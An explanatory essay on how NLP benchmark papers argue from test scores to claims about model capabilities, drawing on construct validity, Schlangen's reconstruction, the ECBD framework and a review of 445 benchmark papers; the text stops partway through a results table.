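# How NLP Benchmark Papers Justify Claims About Model Capabilities, and What Their Test Items Measure

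## Benchmarks, capabilities and validity

A language benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which are computer systems that take in text and produce text in reply. The papers that introduce benchmarks come mostly from machine learning and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They usually name a model ability, called a capability, that the benchmark tests. It may be as narrow as handling negation or as broad as understanding English. Developers, buyers and policymakers read the scores as evidence of what a model can do.

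Whether a score is such evidence is a question of construct validity, a concept NLP researchers took from psychology and educational testing. Psychologists have worked on it since the 1950s because they faced the same problem first. They couldn't observe a person's intelligence or reading ability directly, so they had to infer it from the person's test answers.

### The parts of a benchmark

The reading-comprehension benchmark BoolQ is easy to analyze because its items are short. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of about 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper for a larger benchmark that includes BoolQ, prints one of the items. Its passage is about Barq's, an American soft drink, and mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The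 question is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". The reference answer, the one counted as correct, is "no".

The task is the kind of problem the items pose, which in BoolQ is answering a yes/no question about a passage. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. BoolQ uses accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. SuperGLUE's BoolQ test set has 3,245 items, so an accuracy of 85% means about 2,758 matches.

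To interpret that number, we need a floor and a ceiling. "Yes" is the more common answer in BoolQ, and a program that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. The ceiling is less clear. When three of the BoolQ authors carefully relabelled 110 items, the original annotators' answers agreed with theirs 90% of the time. Of the eleven disagreements, six were debatable and five were clear misreadings of the passage. The test set presumably has misreadings too, and a model would have to reproduce them to get a perfect score.

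The score also depends on how researchers present the items to the model. They may train it further on similar items, or only show it a few solved examples in the prompt, the text they feed in. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) report in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that changing details of the prompt can move one model's accuracy on one set of items from 30% to 80%.

Natural language inference (NLI) is another common task in this literature. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave these examples to the roughly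 2,500 online workers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, the collection of 570,000 sentence pairs presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The correct label is the one a sensible reader with ordinary knowledge of the world would choose, which is a looser standard than strict logic.

The reference answer in natural language inference (NLI) is partly a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, and leaves it open if they are about different boats. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences in a pair to a single scene, but some disagreement remained. When four more people labelled about a tenth of the pairs, all five labels, including the writer's, matched on 58% of them. At least three of the five matched on 98%, and the majority label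 serves as the reference answer.

SNLI and BoolQ each test one task. In 2018 researchers began to combine such datasets into suites and make broader claims about what they measured. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing English datasets, four of them in NLI form, and proposed the average of the nine scores as a measure of general language understanding, which they used to rank models. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks, replaced GLUE that year. Its designers weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently, so the 146 test items of the smallest task together count as much as BoolQ's 3,245. Liang and colleagues at Stanford built HELM in 2022 to assess language models "in their totality". They tested 30 models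 on 42 scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language, using seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. According to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the suite has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

### From a score to a capability

Suppose a model gets 85% on BoolQ. People might report this as "the model scored 85% on these items", "the model does this task well" or "the model has this capability" (say, reading comprehension). These are different claims that need different evidence, but it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing.

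"The model scored 85% on these items" describes a test result, which anyone with the model, the items and the prompt can check by running the test again.

The claim that a model does a task well extends to items it has not been tested on. The standard error of the model's accuracy measures part of the uncertainty in that claim. For a proportion *p* over *n* items it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 0.85 on 3,245 items. If the items are a random draw from some population of questions, the model's true accuracy on that population probably lies between 83.8% and 86.2%. Clark and colleagues mostly kept a Google query only if it began with a word such as "did" or "is", a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results, and an annotator could find a paragraph there that settled the question. The margin of error applies to questions of that sort, not to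 yes/no questions about a tenancy agreement. The calculation fails altogether under contamination, where the test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data, because the model may have memorised the answers.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, say that nobody has a general method for proving that a set of test items measures the task it stands for, and that researchers can only strengthen the link between the two. The philosopher of science Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that many researchers make little effort to do so and often read benchmark scores "naively" as task performance.

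The claim "the model has this capability" goes further still. The passage for the Barq's item never mentions Pepsi, so a reader has to find the remark about bottling and also know that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rival companies. A model that had learned enough about soft drinks could answer correctly without the passage. Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question performed very poorly, which is reassuring, but only about the models of 2019.

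A capability claim also leads people to expect related abilities. A person who understands what they read can usually summarise it, follow instructions written in it and notice when it contradicts itself. Freiesleben points out that people interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described another person, and generalise accordingly. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and care little how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

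*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on tasks in constructed languages. The tasks were difficult for models that had performed strongly on established reasoning and language benchmarks. One explanation is that the new tasks test something outside the benchmarks' definition of reasoning. The paper instead argues that at least some of the established benchmarks do not ensure that success requires the capability they name. On this view, much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction that is sensitive to meaning, which the new tasks also require. That is plausible, but the gap in scores is not enough to establish it, because either set of tests may be faulty, and an unfamiliar format can make a task hard for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

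In measurement theory, the study of how to build and judge tests, a "construct" is an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from behaviour, such as a person's creativity. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's language understanding is a construct in this sense, and that a benchmark is a test that estimates it from the model's visible output. Developers can also read every number inside a model, but the numbers alone don't show what they represent. Freiesleben reads the work on model internals as mainly identifying mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and as still fragmentary for anything as broad as reasoning.

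### What validity means

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the testing profession's main guidance. Three American professional bodies publish it jointly, one for psychologists and two for specialists in educational research and measurement. The 2014 edition defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for the test's proposed uses. Liu and colleagues adopt this definition for NLP benchmarks.

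On this definition, validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. The BoolQ score might be a good basis for choosing between two models that will answer search queries from Wikipedia, but a poor basis for claiming that one of them understands English. Evidence for the first interpretation does not establish the second. Validation therefore has to begin with someone stating what the scores mean and what they are for.

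Testers distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. One kind, traditionally called content validity, concerns whether the items cover the important aspects of the capability and whether the designers can justify the format and scoring rule. For a reading test, someone has to decide which kinds of text and question count as reading, then check that the items include them.

The other kinds rest on correlations across test-takers. For example, a researcher gives thirty models two tests and checks whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of the same or closely related abilities. Two reading tests from independent teams should rank models in roughly the same order. (Freiesleben calls agreement between two tests of the same task "concurrent" validity and keeps "convergent" for related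 capabilities such as reasoning and working memory.) A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not correlate with measures of distinct abilities. If scores on a reading test correlate with scores on a trivia quiz, the reading test may be measuring factual knowledge instead of reading.

Criterion validity means a test score predicts some outcome outside the test. In Freiesleben's example, a person uses reasoning scores to pick a model for filling in tax forms. That person needs to know that reasoning scores correlate strongly with skill at filling in tax forms.

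*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same vocabulary, although theorists disagree about what validity is. The 2014 *Standards* treats these kinds of validity as sources of evidence about a single thing, and which of them a benchmark needs depends on the claim. Criterion evidence may be enough to support the claim that a score predicts success with tax forms, but predicting that success well is not enough to show that a model understands what it reads.

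### Two ways for a test to fail

A test can measure less than the construct or more than it. Testers call the first problem construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the capability it names. For example, a team might announce a benchmark for understanding written English that consists of 5,000 encyclopaedia paragraphs, each with one factual question whose answer is in a single sentence. Every item is sound, but the benchmark has no stories with unreliable narrators, sarcastic emails or recipes in which the order of the steps matters. A score of 95% shows that a model can find facts in expository prose. Adding another 50,000 paragraphs of the same sort would reduce the margin of error, but the benchmark still wouldn't test the other kinds of reading.

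Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the named capability. For example, a negation benchmark might have 100 items and accept only a bare "yes" or "no". Two models each work out 90 answers correctly, but one always replies in a single word, while the other adds an explanation to 30 of its correct answers. The scoring program marks those 30 wrong, so the models score 90 and 60 solely because of formatting. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so that researchers can tell a formatting failure from a failure at the task.

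Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. Suppose the people who wrote the negation items used the word "never" almost only when the right answer was "no". This pattern is an annotation artifact, a trace of how people wrote the items that gives away the answer. A model that learned it could use it as a shortcut, a way to answer correctly without the named capability, and score 90 with no grasp of negation.

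Bowman and Dahl set minimal conditions for a valid benchmark. They guard against underrepresentation by asking that the items reflect the full range of language in the relevant domain and plausibly test every behaviour the task calls for. To limit irrelevant variance, they also ask that the items be free enough of artifacts that no system could come close to human scores without those behaviours. They know of no simple test for whether a benchmark meets these conditions.

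The remedies can also conflict. Adding sarcastic emails to the reading test would widen its coverage, but it would also make scores depend on knowledge of how people behave in offices. The benchmark's definition of the capability determines whether that knowledge is part of understanding written English or distorts the scores.

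## How papers argue from a task to a capability

The paper that introduces a benchmark is the place to look for a definition of the capability it tests. The papers for GLUE, SuperGLUE and BoolQ each name a capability, but only BoolQ's explains in much detail why a model should need that capability to score well.

### What three papers claim

In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues start by describing people's understanding of language as "general, flexible, and robust", and say they want to encourage models that come closer to it. They say they chose existing datasets for the main benchmark because NLP researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favourable.

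Wang and colleagues base their argument for generality on training data. Some of the datasets are small (one has 634 training examples), so they expected a model that carried knowledge from one task to another to outperform separate models for each task. This is a reason to think that a high average score requires shared knowledge, but it doesn't show what that knowledge is.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues publicly asked NLP researchers to suggest tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected many for licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They then tested people and BERT, a leading language model at the time, on the remaining tasks, and dropped any that BERT already did too well or that people couldn't do without extensive training. They also required tasks to test the ability "to understand and reason about texts in English". The paper states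 this requirement in one sentence, and the screening it describes is for difficulty, format and licence.

The SuperGLUE paper labels individual datasets briefly, calling COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) "a causal reasoning task". One COPA item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut". A person might well answer by thinking about what causes shadows, but the label comes with no argument that a model must do the same.

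Clark and colleagues say that BoolQ's questions need "difficult entailment-like inference", which means working out something that the passage implies but doesn't state. One question asks whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and the passage says that they reached the finals once and lost. Clark and colleagues suggest that ordinary search queries are this demanding because people who want a simple fact tend to ask "When was Obama born?", not "Was Obama born in 1962?", and save yes/no questions for more complicated matters. The questions and passages also rarely contain negation, so to answer "no", a reader usually has to notice that one positive statement rules out another.

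| Benchmark | Capability named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | General language understanding | Researchers already regard the nine tasks as challenging, and a high average should take knowledge that the tasks share |
| SuperGLUE | General-purpose understanding of English | The eight tasks are hard for models of 2019, and most college-educated speakers can do them |
| COPA (in SuperGLUE) | Causal reasoning | The model must pick the cause or effect of a sentence from two options |
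| Winograd Schema Challenge (in SuperGLUE) | Everyday knowledge and commonsense reasoning | The designers meant the choice of who or what a pronoun refers to to depend on them |
| MultiRC (in SuperGLUE) | Reading comprehension across sentences | The designers meant each question to draw on facts from several sentences |
| BoolQ | Entailment-like inference | The authors sorted items by the inference they need, and models scored well below people |

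Papers on the same task don't always name the same capabilities. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) collects the claims made for popular benchmarks in eight NLP tasks. Within each task, the claims overlapped but often differed. The papers for two summarisation benchmarks, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, both made a claim about language understanding. The XSum paper also aimed to test whether models can produce new wording and handle varied subjects, while the CNN/Daily Mail paper also mentioned knowledge from outside the benchmark. Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners, mostly academic researchers, to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines each task, on a scale from 1 to 6. For NLI, the ratings ranged from 2 to 6.

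### Schlangen's reconstruction

David Schlangen, a computational linguist, thinks benchmark papers usually leave the argument from task to capability implicit. Schlangen reconstructed it in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) and restated it in *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020). It runs roughly as follows:

1. To do a task T well, an agent must have a certain set of capabilities, C_T.
2. Competent speakers have these capabilities and use them when they use language. In symbols, C_T ⊆ C_L, where C_L is everything that makes up a speaker's competence.
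3. A researcher who builds a model that does T well has therefore modelled C_T.
4. So progress on T is progress towards modelling competent language use, and T is a good task if C_T is interesting.

In COPA's case, T is choosing the more plausible cause or effect, and C_T includes causal reasoning.

The claim that an agent *must* have C_T is the hardest to support. The usual evidence is that people use C_T when they do the task, which doesn't show that every system must. Schlangen notes that a model may be able to do a task without a capability that people need for it, because the model exploits statistical patterns that people couldn't pick up. A program that only counted words in a large collection of text might choose "The sun was rising" because "shadow" appears near "sun" more often than near "cut".

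The ratio P(high score | C) / P(high score | no C) measures how strongly a high score supports the claim that a model has capability C. Human performance on the task helps us estimate the numerator, since people have C and score well. For the denominator, we need evidence from machines that lack C. If half of all systems without causal reasoning would do well on COPA, a high score can at most double the odds that a model has it.

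Schlangen also asks how easily a claim about C_T could turn out to be false. "Task T involves the capability to do task T" is true by definition, so it is uninformative. "Task T involves working out the grammatical structure of a sentence" could be false, so it is worth testing. "COPA involves causal reasoning" is hard to test until someone specifies how reasoning about causes differs from remembering which things go together.

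Even if the task needs the capability, the dataset may not represent the task. Schlangen imagines an image description dataset where every image shows a giraffe. All the descriptions could be accurate, but a model trained on them would learn only to describe giraffes. A real case is QNLI, one of the nine datasets in GLUE. Wang and colleagues built it from questions and Wikipedia sentences, and the model has to predict whether the sentence contains the answer. They later found that models could solve the first release as an easier task than the one they had described, and replaced it. Schlangen suggests collecting a second dataset that implements the same task differently, because a model that has learned the task should do well on both.

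A model can also get a high score by memorizing answers from its training data. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2021) in which the language model BART answered general-knowledge questions without looking anything up. Its accuracy on one dataset dropped from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data, so nearly all of its success came from overlap between the training and test sets.

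The last step, from progress on T to progress on language, needs two further assumptions, which Schlangen calls separability and exhaustivity in *Language Tasks and Language Games*. Separability means that researchers can model C_T apart from the rest of a speaker's competence without harming the rest. Exhaustivity means that T brings out the whole capability, so that a model of causal reasoning built for COPA would also work for a news report or a medical history. If exhaustivity fails, the researcher has modelled only the kind of causal reasoning that COPA requires.

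Schlangen was writing about models trained on a benchmark's training examples and then tested on that benchmark. Their scores measure how well a learning method can acquire the skill from that dataset. Schlangen compares this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the tests, which people would normally think undermines the tests' value. The objection is weaker when researchers show a model only a few examples in the prompt, unless its earlier training included similar items.

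### The support that papers offer

Papers often support a capability claim with a judgement about what the task demands. In the paper for MNLI, an NLI dataset, Williams and colleagues (2018, quoted in Schlangen) write that a model "must handle" phenomena such as quantification, tense and belief. But a test item can contain a phenomenon without requiring a model to handle it. For example, a model can ignore tense and still correctly judge that "She had left before the rain began" entails "Someone left".

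Designers can also tell item writers to aim for a capability, but a model may still find an easier way to the answer. MultiRC asked its writers for questions that rely on several sentences. One passage says that one of Susan's five friends couldn't come to her birthday party because she was sick, and then that all five friends showed up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. A careful reader would put the two facts together, but a model could guess "yes" because children's stories tend to end well.

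Looser instructions give even less support. The workers who wrote questions for SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension benchmark, received one good example, one bad example and encouragement to use their own wording. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, say that people with so little guidance tend to write simple questions, which a model can answer by matching words. More guidance can also cause problems, because writers may copy the examples. Tedeschi and colleagues cite Parmar and colleagues (2023), who studied the instructions for 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that an average of about 73% of the examples shared a few clear patterns. Models often failed to generalise beyond those patterns.

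Experts can instead tag finished items with the skills each one requires, as Clark and colleagues did for BoolQ. They judged that in 38.7% of items the passage directly asserts or refutes what the question asks, perhaps in different words. Other items require an example or counterexample (11.8%), world knowledge (8.5%) or a clue in how the passage describes things (8.5%). In 6.6%, the reader must notice that the passage would have mentioned something if it were true. The remaining 25.9% require some other inference.

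These tags are useful evidence about BoolQ's content, but they describe how a person would justify an answer, and a single overall score doesn't show which items a model gets right. Suppose a model answers every paraphrase item correctly and answers "yes" to everything else. If about 62% of the other items have the answer "yes", as in the dataset as a whole, this model would score 38.7% + 0.62 × 61.3%, or about 77%. BERT scored no higher after training on BoolQ, at 76.7%, though it probably got some of the harder items right and some of the paraphrases wrong. Separate scores for each tag would help distinguish BERT from the hypothetical model.

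Other benchmarks take their items from exams for people. RACE uses English-language exams for Chinese school pupils, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses standardised science tests. Dunietz and colleagues point out that exams rarely ask about things most people find obvious. An examiner has no reason to ask whether a character who has left the kitchen is still in it, because any pupil who can read the story knows. A model might answer the harder questions correctly but get this one wrong, so a test of comprehension for pupils may not test comprehension in a model.

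Some benchmark designers keep only the questions that an existing model gets wrong, or ask people to write questions that defeat it. This removes shortcuts that the model could use, but the remaining items depend on that model's weaknesses. Tedeschi and colleagues warn that adding many such items may overemphasise rare events, and that question writers may concentrate on a few properties of one model. The filter also favours items with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

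### Hard for models, easy for people

As the table shows, the SuperGLUE and BoolQ papers also appeal to difficulty. BoolQ's best model scored 80.4% and people scored 90%, a gap that Clark and colleagues cite as proof of difficulty. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues report average scores of 71.5 for their best BERT-based system and 89.8 for people.

The gap between human and model scores on SuperGLUE is weak evidence that models lack the understanding of English that lets people do well. This is partly because its designers had dropped the tasks on which BERT did too well. The larger problem is that a low score shows that items are hard for a model, but not why. The model may lack the named capability, but it may also have had too few training examples, or the format or labelling rules may have been unclear.

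*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) shows how much a model's score can depend on the amount of training data. RTE and MNLI are both NLI datasets in GLUE, and people do about equally well on them, at 93.6% and roughly 92%. BERT scored 70.1% on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and about 86% on MNLI, which has 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 MNLI examples, its MNLI score fell to about 62%. Much of BERT's trouble with RTE came from having seen few examples, so its RTE score alone doesn't show that it was poor at inference.

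WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, is an even clearer case. In May 2019 no system on the GLUE leaderboard beat a program that always gave the more common answer, which scored 65.1%, while people scored 95.9%. Nangia and Bowman called tasks of this kind a serious blind spot for neural networks. By July the best systems had reached 90.4%, an improvement Wang and colleagues credit to a method of generating extra training data. The scores are compatible with either of two explanations: the extra data may have taught the models common sense, or WNLI's items may have needed less of it than people thought.

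Benchmarks also become less difficult as models improve. GLUE's best average passed the human estimate within about a year of the benchmark's release. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The later model used tools, which may account for part of the rise. An argument that these questions test reasoning because models fail them would have lost most of its support in under two years, even though the questions might test reasoning as well as they ever did.

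After models scored highly on GLUE, Wang and colleagues said that it was no longer a suitable measure of progress, and that there was still plenty of room to improve towards its goals. They didn't conclude that the models understood English. They had some independent grounds for this, because models still did much worse than people on a separate diagnostic set. But if a low score counts as evidence that models lack understanding, and a high score as evidence that the benchmark is no longer suitable, no result on the main benchmark could show that a model understands English.

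Dunietz and colleagues compare searching for hard questions to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. Some of the exercises will help, but the athlete has no reason to expect them to cover what sprinting requires.

### How researchers measure human performance

The argument from difficulty also needs a human score, which can shift by several points depending on how it is collected. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired non-expert online workers. They read brief instructions for each task and practised on 20 examples, and those who got at least 65% right went on to the test. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. This gave a human average of 87.1, which later systems on GLUE had to beat.

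Nangia and Bowman call this estimate conservative, and their results suggest that it is. On the grammaticality task, where a perfect score is 100 and uninformed guessing gets 0, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. On the items where all five workers agreed, the human average across GLUE was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5.

BERT easily outscored the workers on one GLUE task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT could learn the labelling rule from 364,000 labelled pairs. The workers had to guess at it, because Nangia and Bowman had found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels. When BERT trained on only 1,000 pairs, it scored below the workers, so much of its original lead probably came from learning how this dataset was labelled.

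Tedeschi and colleagues criticise the "superhuman" claims that followed from comparisons like these. When they wrote, the top systems scored above the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, counting its two diagnostic sets, but people and systems had mostly answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, for example, people scored 89% on 100 items, about 3% of the test set. The standard error of that score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 percentage points, so the human score on the full set could plausibly be between 83% and 95%. The best system's 92.4% is within that range.

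The human scores also aren't comparable with each other. Most SuperGLUE baselines use a majority vote, which can be more accurate than the typical annotator, but one averages individual scores. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with no figure for one task. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay made some workers less careful.

Wrong reference answers also distort the comparison between people and systems. Tedeschi and colleagues found a BoolQ item that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is "yes". A MultiRC item labels "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Careful people lose points on such items, while a system may learn a pattern from the training data that leads it to the listed answer.

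Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that these comparisons don't show that models are better than people at language. They add that, without fairer comparisons, nobody can claim that people are better either. A properly collected baseline would settle who scores higher on the items, but researchers would still need a reason to think the items require the capability.

### Suites and general understanding

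GLUE and SuperGLUE make the broadest claims, and Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark could support them. They compare such suites to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Like the museum, a suite is a finite collection that particular people assembled for particular reasons, so Raji and colleagues think it can't stand for language understanding in general.

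Raji and colleagues also object to how GLUE's designers chose its tasks. The designers used available datasets that researchers found interesting, whereas we'd expect a test of general understanding to include tasks picked systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves. Raji and colleagues say the resulting benchmark leaves out pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean, and doesn't deal properly with negation. It also mixes knowledge of English, which a speaker can reuse on almost any subject, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

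The argument from finiteness seems too strong to me on its own, because every test is finite. A driving test covers a few streets, and we still take it as evidence about other streets because we know roughly what driving involves and can check that the test includes junctions, parking and traffic. The objection about selection is more serious. Nobody has said what the full range of language understanding is, so nobody can check whether nine tasks are a fair sample of it.

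Despite this objection, suites are still useful for the more modest purpose of tracking progress. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to give competing teams the same training data and have a referee score their programs. Raji and colleagues describe how this made steady progress visible. Researchers who used to get new results twice a year could now test their ideas every hour.

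GLUE has served as a shared measure in the same way. The strongest baseline with no pretraining (prior training on large amounts of text) beyond the level of single words averaged 63.7. A system built on ELMo, an early pretrained model, averaged 66.5, OpenAI's GPT 72.8, and BERT 80.2. These results are good evidence that pretraining helps across a varied set of tasks, whether or not the tasks measure understanding. Raji and colleagues accept that suites are useful in this way, but object to what people go on to claim. When a Microsoft model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

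Dunietz and colleagues propose that designers decide what a reader should understand from a text before writing questions about it. They complain that the questions in most reading tests cover the text haphazardly. Each BoolQ paragraph, for instance, comes with a single question, so most of its content goes untested.

For short stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four groups of questions, drawn from research on what people attend to when they read. A reader should know where people and things are, what happens and in what order, how events cause other events, and why characters act as they do. In one example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A system that understood the story could say that Rover is in the house at the end, that it is still raining, and that he came in because he would rather not get wet. Dunietz and colleagues call the four groups a minimum,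 since they leave out things like a story's message.

Designers can check their items against this definition. A story test with no questions about motives, for example, would be incomplete. The definition also weakens the worry that a model might reach the right answers by an unexpected route, because Dunietz and colleagues define comprehension by what a system can work out from a text, however many steps of reasoning that takes. The model must still get its answers from the story, which is one reason they prefer fiction that isn't already in its training data. But the definition covers only stories, and a contract or a scientific paper would need another. Scoring is also harder than with yes/no answers, because people accept many explanations of why a dog came in from the rain, and Dunietz and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem.

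## What reviews of benchmark papers have found

The GLUE, SuperGLUE and BoolQ papers leave much of their argument unstated, but three famous papers may not be typical, and a critic can choose which gaps to point out. An audit reduces both problems by asking the same questions about every paper. Liu and colleagues asked 20 questions about the BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM papers, and Bean and colleagues asked 21 about 445 papers. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, also read the test items.

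### A worksheet from educational testing

Liu and colleagues adapted evidence-centered design, a framework for designing educational tests that Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond published in 2003. It treats a test as a way to gather evidence about what students can do. Suppose a school wants to know which pupils need extra reading classes. The test's designers have to decide which abilities matter and write questions that test them. They must include enough questions, present them to everyone in the same way, and turn the answers into a judgement about each pupil. A mistake at any step can make the result misleading. For example, if some pupils get their questions in smaller print, the test partly measures eyesight.

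Liu and colleagues call their version Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). It divides the design of a benchmark into five modules:

- The capability module defines what the benchmark is meant to measure.
- The content module is the pool of available items.
- The adaptation module covers how researchers prepare a model for the items, through further training or the prompt.
- The assembly module covers which items from the pool go into the test, and whether they provide enough evidence.
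- The evidence module covers how the benchmark scores each response and combines the scores.

For each module, the designers must describe what they chose, justify the choice and support the justification with evidence. For the items of a negation benchmark, they would describe the sentences and explain why answering correctly requires understanding negation. That explanation is only a hypothesis, so they would have to support it, perhaps by asking linguists to check the items. The evidence module has two parts, scoring and combining, so there are eighteen questions about the modules. The worksheet starts with two more, about who or what will take the test and what the results are for.

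### What the worksheet found in three benchmarks

One team member read each benchmark's paper, then reread it while filling in the worksheet. At least two others checked the answers against the paper.

None of the three papers says much about who should use the scores or how. HELM lets users pick the scenarios and metrics that matter to them. This is reasonable for a suite that covers so many situations, but users must also work out whether the scores are valid for their purpose.

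Liu and colleagues point out that the SuperGLUE paper neither defines narrower abilities such as "causal reasoning" nor explains how they contribute to general language understanding. If a model gains ten points on COPA, its average over the eight equally weighted tasks rises by 1.25 points, but the paper gives no reason to think the model's understanding of English has improved by a corresponding amount.

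HELM does make this connection. It aims to measure how useful a system is in practice, using seven qualities that it says make a system useful, including accuracy and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). But it describes accuracy as an umbrella term for each scenario's "standard accuracy-like metric". Because this defines accuracy as whatever the metric returns, no evidence could show that the metric measures it wrongly.

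HELM also reuses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. Its bias metric counts words in a model's output that its designers associate with particular groups, such as the surnames "gomez" and "martinez" for Hispanic people, and compares the counts with equal representation. Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why HELM uses these groups or why equal representation is the right standard. They also found no argument that BoolQ's items, which Clark and colleagues did not design to bring out bias, would do so. The expected answer to every BoolQ question is "yes" or "no", so counting surnames in the answers seems unlikely to reveal any bias.

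Liu and colleagues also found gaps in the more technical modules. The BoolQ and SuperGLUE papers don't specify how to prepare a model, so two teams can report scores on the same benchmark after preparing their models very differently. HELM gives every model the same five solved examples for a given dataset, but it uses at most 1,000 items from each dataset and doesn't specify exactly how it selects them.

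When the papers justify their metrics at all, they tend to say that a metric is standard or that earlier work used it. Using the same metric makes results comparable, but it doesn't show that the metric measures the capability. ROUGE-2, a common metric for summaries, counts the pairs of adjacent words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. "The company sued the bank" and "The bank sued the company" share three of their four word pairs, although they differ in who sued whom.

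Liu and colleagues conclude that the three papers describe their choices more than they justify them, and rarely report evidence that the choices are valid. This seems a little harsh on BoolQ, since Clark and colleagues report inference tags and a test without the passage. The conclusion fits SuperGLUE better, because it relies mainly on difficulty to justify its choices.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

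Three benchmarks are too few to show how common these gaps are. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then screened out papers that were not mainly about a new benchmark for text or images, leaving 522. Human reviewers cut these to 445. To check the automatic step, Bean and colleagues sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review.

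Twenty-nine specialists read the papers, with one main reviewer for each. A random sample of 46 papers got two independent reviews, so that Bean and colleagues could measure how far reviewers agreed. They used a statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of papers on which two reviewers gave the same answer, and *k* is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by picking answers at random. On a yes/no question, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which Bean and colleagues call moderate, but it varied widely between questions.

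| Finding | Share | Kappa for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the capability | 78.2% of benchmarks | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 0.32 |
| Uses convenience sampling, alone or with other methods | 39.3% of benchmarks | 0.12 |
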